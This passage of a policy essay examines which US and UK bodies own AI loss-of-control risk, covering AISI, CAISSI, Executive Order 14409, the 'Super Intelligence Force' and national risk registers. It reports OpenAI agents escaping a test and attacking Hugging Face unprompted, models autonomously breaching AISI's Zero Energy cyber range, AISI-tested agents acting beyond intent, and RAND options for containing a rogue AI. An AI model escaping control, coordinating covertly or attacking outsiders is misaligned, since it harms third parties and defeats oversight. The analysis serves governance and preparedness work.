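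The American institute has changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST (2025). In September 2026, the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The Center's name soon changed to match, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

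NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the Center's current mandate, which is to be industry's main contact in government for testing. The Center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards. The evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The Center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a body that might one day regulate the same companies.

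The Center also has a small budget, with Congress giving it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the Center could hire.

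ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Center still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and it has issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Those practices cover the kind of accident OpenAI had in July, but developers don't have to follow them.

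### The December 2026 test

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence.

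The new network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but left none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
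| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Working without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its networks before.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The result is good evidence of what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, or if the model escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

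The test also reflects well on the institute. AISI had an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the testing took four days once the network existed, which a new regulator could not have done in its first year.

But who in government had to act on the finding? OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI said they supported OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also decided which safeguards were good enough for release.

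The NCSC gave the official response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that frontier models change the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Regulators of essential services such as energy and transport can go further and require operators to manage cyber risks.

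All of these bodies deal with the possible victims. No British official had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards justified the release, and neither British officials nor the American Center had the power to stop it. The release may well have been reasonable, but no minister had to make that judgement and defend it to Parliament.

### Five possible extensions

The mildest change is to put an institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government promised to do this for AISI in its reply to a 2024 committee report, to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. The government had not kept that promise by early December 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length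 from ministers, without regulatory powers. A statute would make the institute harder to close, but by itself would not have changed what happened in December.

A power to demand access would matter when a company refuses to give it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. Access could also make it easier to compare different companies' models. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other laboratories' models. The law would have to cover models with their safeguards off and models used only inside the company, since a right to test the public product would miss both. Britain could enforce such a power more easily against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London,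 than against a developer that could leave the British market.

A duty to report to the legislature would cost little and require no power over companies. Britain's Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser, already reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a reply. If AISI had a similar duty for serious findings, a minister would have had to tell Parliament what the government would do about GPT-6.2 Astra, even if it planned to do nothing. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers.

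Setting standards is closer to what the institutes do now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but is "not seeking to mandate requirements". An institute can write standards without enforcing them. NIST, for example, writes security standards for the US government's computers, and the commerce secretary can make them compulsory for federal agencies. Legislators could similarly let the institute draft containment standards for AI and have another body enforce them.

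A power to block or correct models would turn the institute into a regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making it a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. A public petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, asks that AISI be able to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat.

A British block in December might have achieved little. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have been on sale elsewhere, and a hacker abroad could have used it against British networks. Blocking works better against dangers that arise where a company develops or runs a model, such as a model escaping from a London laboratory. The American government could do much more, because it has jurisdiction over OpenAI.

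A blocking power also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government should make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them. This suggests having the institute test models and make recommendations, with a minister deciding by a deadline.

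### Would developers still cooperate?

The Tony Blair Institute argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Companies now give it unreleased models with the safeguards off, and they might share less with an organisation that could punish them for what it found. After the July break-in, OpenAI seems to have been more open with METR than with California's attorney general, which gives this argument some support.

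But the attorney general was investigating a possible lawsuit, and companies facing one usually hand over as little as they can. Bank supervisors are a closer comparison. They can punish banks and still routinely see confidential records, because a bank cannot do business without their permission. Compulsion works when a company cannot do without the country's market, which again gives the United States an advantage over Britain.

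Developers may also accept more than the objection assumes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and for governments to require developers to secure their systems. Still, it is easier for a company to endorse evaluations than to obey an evaluator that can stop a launch. A sensible law would set the minimum access that companies must give the institute and let them offer more, perhaps with a promise that the institute will not fine them for problems they disclose early.

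### Can an evaluator also be the regulator?

An institute that approved models would have a reason to defend its own tests. If a model it had approved caused a disaster, admitting that the tests were poor would mean admitting that the approval was wrong. Staff might stand by a weak test for too long, or avoid looking for dangers that would embarrass them.

Many regulators face this conflict. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves drugs and also monitors their side effects afterwards. Keeping testing and decisions in one agency also helps decision-makers understand what the tests can and cannot detect.

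The conflict is worst after a failure, when someone has to find out whether the regulator was at fault. In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department so that crash investigators would not have to judge the department they worked for. An AI institute could test models and even regulate them if a different body investigated serious incidents. AISI and the Center could also check each other's methods, although both depend on the same few companies for access.

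### Ministers can redirect what they create

Lutnick reshaped the American Center in 2025 without a new law, which shows how easily a government can change an institute's purpose. The Center's duties now combine testing with promoting American technology. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). If the same staff could block models, companies with friends in the White House might hope for gentler tests, and their rivals might fear harsher ones.

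British ministers have similar freedom, and changed AISI's name and scope in 2025. The institute is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the prime minister's AI adviser at the time of the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This closeness helps warnings reach the prime minister quickly, but makes it harder for the institute to criticise government policy in public.

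A statute could protect an institute by giving its director a fixed term and letting it publish findings without a minister's approval. A fixed term may not prevent dismissal, as Trump's removal of a nuclear commissioner showed, and ministers could still cut the institute's budget. Complete independence would also weaken accountability, since Parliament can question a minister who controls the institute. An independent institute would need its own duty to appear before Parliament, and a minister would still have to answer for what the government did with its findings.

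## National security agencies as owners of loss-of-control risk

In the United States, responsibility for evaluating frontier models has been moving from the Commerce Department towards the national security agencies. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made the Commerce Department's safety institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, the narrower job of running classified tests of models' hacking ability. Under an order from June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to warrant early government access. Since October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also led a White House task force on AI.

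### What the agencies bring

Much of the case for these agencies is practical. When a developer hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off, the model is valuable to thieves and foreign governments. The security agencies already have the buildings, networks and cleared staff to protect it. Some NSA staff break into computer systems for a living, so they are well placed to judge whether a model can do the same.

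National security agencies also work around the clock. The attack on Hugging Face ended too quickly for a regulator that starts by requesting documents to respond in time. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, already divides up the work in a serious cyber incident and has the intelligence director's office gather what the intelligence agencies know. If the president needs to make a decision, the intelligence director can raise it in person that day.

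The agencies' reach matters most once a model has escaped. A regulator can order a company to switch off its own computers, but an escaped model might have copied itself onto other people's. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned American servers without asking the owners. US Cyber Command, which has long shared its chief with the NSA, can attack servers abroad. If a foreign laboratory lost control of a model and kept quiet about it, American officials would probably learn of it only through the intelligence agencies, if at all.

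The agencies have no general power to tell an American company how to develop a model, and the June order did not change that.

### Executive Order 14409

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Agencies must, for example, set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and help rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and works like this:

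1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.
2. They set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
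4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and a final clause states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German technology site heise online, questions how free the choice is and describes developers as "voluntold". The criticism has some merit because the federal government is a large customer and hard to refuse, but a developer that ignored the NSA would break no law.

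*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order Trump signed as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so the voluntary design was probably not a last-minute concession to industry.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the framework. CBS News reported in September that they had not published a finished version. They may have finished it without publishing it, since the tests are classified and the order does not require publication. The NSA also does not have to announce which models it has designated, so the public may never learn whether GPT-6.2 Astra is one of them.

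### Does a hacking threshold catch loss of control?

The order does not mention loss of control, and its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. But loss-of-control risk and cyber capabilities overlap a good deal. A model that can break into a well-defended network is also better equipped to escape a test environment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at hacking. The NSA's tests would probably identify many of the models whose escape would do the most harm.

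But a capability test measures what a model can do when asked. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without being asked to, and that was most of the problem. Predicting such behaviour takes other tests, such as giving a model an impossible task and watching what it does. Biden's memorandum came closer to this by directing the Commerce Department's institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. A model might also get out of control with little hacking, for instance by persuading an employee to give it access. A model that was good at persuasion but mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold.

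The timing is also wrong, because the 30 days come before a planned release and so would not have applied to OpenAI's internal prototype. A developer could still submit such a prototype, since the order lets developers ask about models under development. But the NSA would then decide whether the model was covered, not whether the developer's test environment was properly sealed.

At most, then, the order makes the NSA responsible for assessing one ingredient of the risk.

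### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", can mislead readers of official documents. Researchers generally use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, uses it for ordinary AI. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and old rules and contracts keep the old wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

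On the day he signed that order, Trump also published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) confirm in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" there means AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". It asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It also refers vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

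Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have. The force's work became clearer at its first meeting, on 15 October. This table is based on Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

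| Leader | Regular job | Part in the Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Leads the Force; carries out the accord with the national cyber director |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

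The group is less military than its chairman's title suggests. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and had his confirmation hearing as intelligence director only in July. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), he now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for a spy chief. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes part of the task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Congress created the post of intelligence director to coordinate rival intelligence agencies, with mixed results.

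The Force adopted a charter at that meeting and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, led by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest the federal government has come to assigning someone the problem of loss of control, although so far the council has only been asked to study it.

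Michael's committee, which is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems, could make a more immediate difference. In July, ten days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's public announcement. The Force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

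It has few means of carrying out that threat. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force is concentrating on current law and that Clayton expects the FTC or the Justice Department to handle any wrongdoing. Neither has a rule on containment to enforce. But current law offers more than the Force has used. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial preparedness, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

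In a CNBC interview on 20 October, Clayton said recommendations would come soon but would not commit to a date. The main result by early December was a set of deadlines. On 3 December, the Force's leaders and AI companies agreed on dates for four central goals of the accord, including the end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This is quick for a government task force, but the accord is not binding, and the Force will close about six weeks after the auditor deadline unless Trump extends it.

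The Force has improved ownership in one way. Congress can now summon Clayton to explain a failure, at least until February, though he could fairly answer that Congress has given him no authority over the companies.

### Who checks a secret test?

The NSA helps set the cyber standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The NSA's director must consult other officials, but doesn't need their agreement.

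The NSA's history gives some reason to worry. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever designed it could have built in a back door. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built one in, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Outsiders could find the weakness because the standard was public, but they could not check a classified benchmark in this way.

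The agencies can reasonably reply that some secrecy is necessary. A published set of hacking tests would help attackers, and developers could train their models on it, deliberately or not. But agencies can keep the tests secret and still publish other information. AISI published its Zero Energy results with the number of runs, the cost and the limitations, without revealing how the models got in.

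The Federation proposes keeping the tests classified and adding independent assessors. To assess the evaluations, the Pentagon would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

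This is a sensible plan, and cheaper than building a new body. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. Several do depend on the Pentagon, however, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to complain if the NSA set the threshold to suit itself. Adding a second sponsor, such as Congress's own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, would help.

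For now, a mistake by the NSA does little harm, because being covered only leads to an invitation to share the model. The objection would become much more serious if Congress made sharing mandatory.

### Agencies that want the technology for themselves

The security agencies are also customers for frontier AI, and the June order calls for the best technology to be "deployed rapidly". When the NSA's testers find that a model has a dangerous skill, such as breaking into networks, some of their colleagues will want to use it, because the agency breaks into networks itself.

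The same tension already exists over software flaws. The NSA knew of a serious one in Windows and built a hacking tool around it instead of telling Microsoft. Someone stole the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disrupt hospitals across England. An agency that discovers how to get round a model's safeguards will face a similar choice between fixing the problem and exploiting it.

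Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael, who publicly argued the Pentagon's side, is now designing the channel through which laboratories report their own failures. A company in a contract dispute with his department might hesitate to use it.

Supporters of the agencies can point to the US Naval Reactors programme, which both develops the Navy's reactors and oversees their safety. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Military commanders also have a strong reason to keep the weapons they depend on under control. But the programme is a specialised organisation whose director serves an eight-year term, which protects safety decisions from commanders who want to move faster. A testing unit inside the NSA could have similar protection,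 but the June order doesn't provide it.

### Methods designed for human opponents

Security agencies usually start by asking who is behind an attack and what that person wants. Section 4 of the June order follows this pattern by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. The July break-in had no human attacker, so an agency that began by looking for one would have lost hours.

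British law has the same emphasis. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5, the domestic security service, the task of protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and people trying to overthrow parliamentary democracy. These threats all come from people, but the list isn't exhaustive, so MI5 could probably treat an escaped model as a threat too.

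Some of the methods still transfer well. Agencies that worry about traitors limit what each employee can see, log what people do, and require two people for the most sensitive actions. Researchers working on "AI control" recommend similar precautions for models, in case a model is working against its developer. Security agencies also have experience with accidents. The US Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, for example, responds to accidents with nuclear weapons as well as to terrorist threats.

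Other methods transfer badly to AI. Vetting relies on a person's past, and deterrence on the fear of prison. Counterintelligence officers are used to watching a few suspects over months, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised their attack within days. An agency that took on this risk would need new monitoring tools and people who understand how models behave. AISI and private groups such as METR probably have more of that expertise than any spy agency.

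### Planning for a model that gets loose

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, has produced some of the most detailed studies of how to respond after an AI escapes. Its 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* divides the response into detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can decide what to do, and containing it. The report argues that governments and developers need a shared definition of loss of control and agreed warning signs. Without them, a company can persuade itself that an incident is not serious enough to report.

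In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a huge cyberattack that AI agents seemed to be carrying out. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, terrorists or the AI itself. Quick technical analysis is therefore very valuable, because an official who guesses wrong might retaliate against a country that wasn't involved.

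Containing an AI that has spread around the world may be close to impossible. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by RAND's Michael Vermeer, examines three last resorts: releasing a second AI to hunt down the first, shutting down the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. None looked promising. The second AI might also get out of control, engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and the explosions would do terrible damage and might not work. The best time to act is while the model is still running only on its developer's computers.

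The United States has parts of a plan for that early stage. Michael's committee is working on detection, and the 2016 directive covers coordination between agencies. But no official has clear authority to order a developer to shut down a test. The president might find a suitable power in emergency law, but government lawyers would have to look for it while the agents were running. The emergency orders in H.R. 9925 would provide that authority, though only for the gravest cases.

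Britain has no equivalent of the Super Intelligence Force, but in October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said his service was considering the risk from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He added that he was not predicting anything out of a Hollywood film. Technical advice would come from AISI and the NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In a crisis, ministers and officials would meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee.

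Ministers may soon have a way to act on that advice. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let them direct regulated organisations to act where national security is at risk. Those organisations would include larger data centres, so a minister could probably order a data centre to disconnect an escaped model. The minister could give the same order to the laboratory that built the model only if the law regulated the laboratory too.

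## National risk registers and government chief risk officers

COBR meets once an emergency has begun. The British government uses a classified list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, to decide in advance who should prepare for which emergency. It also publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register, whose 2026 edition came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

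Handling AI this way would need no new agency and hardly any new law, because a prime minister can quickly make a department responsible for a risk. The centre of government can also compare AI with pandemics and power cuts, which no single department is well placed to do, and it can press departments that would rather leave a problem to someone else. Requiring officials to name an owner for every risk makes unowned risks hard to overlook.

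### How a pandemic gets an owner

The system relies on lead departments. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that the department which deals with a subject day to day also assesses its risks and makes sure that plans exist. For a pandemic, the process goes like this:

1. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) owns the risk. Its initials stand beside the title of a classified entry that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.
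2. DHSC writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives the figures from the 2025 register: half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. An older edition of the entry, from the Cabinet Office, makes clear that the scenario does not count on any government measure slowing the disease.
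3. DHSC scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for its likelihood over the next five years, and outside experts challenge the scores. In 2026 a pandemic has a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, which means a chance of 5–25%.
4. The government plans for the scenario. In March 2026 it published a strategy for improving its preparations by 2030.
5. Departments and local emergency services rehearse. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, had three main days, and the government aims to report on it this winter.

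The lead department shares the work with other departments. The UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, every other department would look after its own sector, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

### Why AI has no entry of its own

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers acute risks, which are events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. It removed chronic risks from the register after the 2020 edition, and the 2025 edition discusses AI only in a short passage on how chronic risks differ from acute ones. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* discusses 26 chronic risks in full, including AI.

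The classification changes nearly every step of the process:

| | Acute risk, such as a pandemic | AI as a chronic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | One reasonable worst case, sometimes with variations | Short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | None |
| Owner | A lead department | The published entry names none |
| Usual response | Emergency plans and exercises | Changes in policy |
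| Updates | Whenever the evidence changes | A new analysis before the end of this Parliament |

The government's reason is that probability estimates work badly for problems that are always present and affect everything else. That is fair for many effects of AI, because nobody can sensibly estimate the odds of "job losses" in the next five years the way they would for a flood. But an AI emergency could also be sudden. OpenAI's agents went from leaving each other messages to attacking Hugging Face in about three days, and an analysis that the government may not replace until 2029 is poorly suited to emergencies that develop that quickly.

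The AI entry in the analysis focuses on frontier models and covers bias, fraud, disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, but it does not mention loss of control. It lists AISI among its example mitigations, but the UK government cautions that these examples may not represent current policy.

The 2026 guide partly makes up for this. Whenever the government updates the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make that risk worse. The department that owns an attack on the water supply, for example, has to consider attackers who use AI. This approach covers AI only where it worsens another department's emergency. An emergency that starts with an AI system still has no obvious owner.

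None of the new entries the guide describes is about loss of control either. The closest is a cyberattack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that such an attack has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. The government published the register a week before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, so the register could hardly have taken the break-in into account.

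### The other AI risk register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, the responding minister, did not promise that it would. Instead, he pointed to a separate AI Risk Register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which did include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials had therefore recorded the risk, but in a register that outsiders could not read.

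The Central AI Risk Function ran this register. In February 2024, a minister said the team assessed and monitored AI risks and identified which part of government owned each one (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The science department itself took charge of measures that cut across several owners. According to a follow-up answer on Parallel Parliament, the team worked with "risk owning departments, agencies and regulators" because reducing the risks was a job for the whole government.

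Giving a department ownership of an AI risk works well when it already handles a related problem. The Home Office deals with fraud, so it can own AI-enabled fraud. No department has a similar match for loss of control, which would presumably have fallen to the science department as a cross-cutting risk. The central team relied on departments to share information voluntarily. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* only "encourages" departments to log their AI risks and share them.

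Ministers promised to start publishing the AI Risk Register in spring 2024. As of early December 2026 they don't seem to have done so, and Jarvis described its contents without referring to any public copy. Some of it surely has to stay secret, but the government already publishes a cut-down version of its classified assessment of terrorism and war, so it could do the same for AI. Until it does, Parliament cannot check whether the loss-of-control entry has an owner.

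It is unclear who keeps the register now. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced the break-in, the prime minister broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and sets up an AI taskforce there, but does not mention the register or the team that ran it. If the register and its team moved with AI strategy, they are now in the same department as the National Risk Register, which should make it easier to add loss of control to the national register.

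Ownership at the centre has become somewhat clearer since then. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet, so a fairly senior politician can be asked about AI risk as a whole. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that officials were working out how companies might report near misses.

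The arrangement is awkward because the Cabinet Office has also taken the lead on spreading AI through the civil service, so the same department now promotes AI and guards against its risks. Narayan also disclosed that one of the summer's incidents happened at AISI, when agents in its tests did things that staff had not intended. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. That was the right response, but an internal investigation does not replace an outside check.

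### The proposal for a chief risk officer

*Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, called for a government chief risk officer to do that checking. This officer would deal with risks to the whole country, unlike a chief AI officer, who looks after one agency's use of AI.

The report borrowed the "three lines of defence" model from finance. In a bank, the people who make loans and trades are the first line and manage the risks they take. A separate risk department, under a chief risk officer, sets limits and questions their judgement. Internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. In government, the lead departments would be the first line, the chief risk officer and a small expert staff the second, and independent auditors the third.

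Britain has a first line, the departments that manage risks, and auditors who look at how they do it, but it lacks a strong second line. DHSC writes the pandemic scenario, scores it and plans for it. Experts can criticise the scenario, but there is no senior official outside the department whose main job is to say that the plan is inadequate and to keep saying so until it improves.

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks similarly recommended, in its report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, an Office for Preparedness and Resilience headed by a government chief risk officer. Ministers chose a milder option in their Resilience Framework of December 2022, which created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office to set standards and offer guidance. In 2025, the Cabinet Office merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis managers. This should help plans reflect experience,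 though a team that does both jobs tends to put urgent work ahead of planning.

In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than a lead department, take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It also called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparations and check them. The government kept lead departments, arguing that duplicating their responsibilities at the centre would risk confusion over plans and communications. It gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role alongside them.

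The Cabinet Office has promised panels of independent experts to examine preparations for the most serious risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. This is a step towards the outside checks that *Future Proof* recommended. But the Cabinet Office convenes the panels, and a panel on AI would have to judge the Cabinet Office's own work.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later recommended, in 2024, that frontier AI companies also adopt the three lines, with a risk function separate from the teams that build and release models. The two proposals would support each other, because a government risk officer would learn far more from a counterpart inside a company than from the company's public statements.

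### The American law of 2022 and a Dutch coordinator

The United States has a law on the subject but no equivalent official. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation. It tells the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to:

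- coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, and repeat it every ten years
- add a strategy to federal emergency plans for keeping civilians alive and supplied after a catastrophe
- test the strategy in a national exercise
- recommend further action to Congress.

The list of risks includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. The bill as introduced would have set up a permanent committee of agencies, but the final law gave the work to two officials who already had many other duties.

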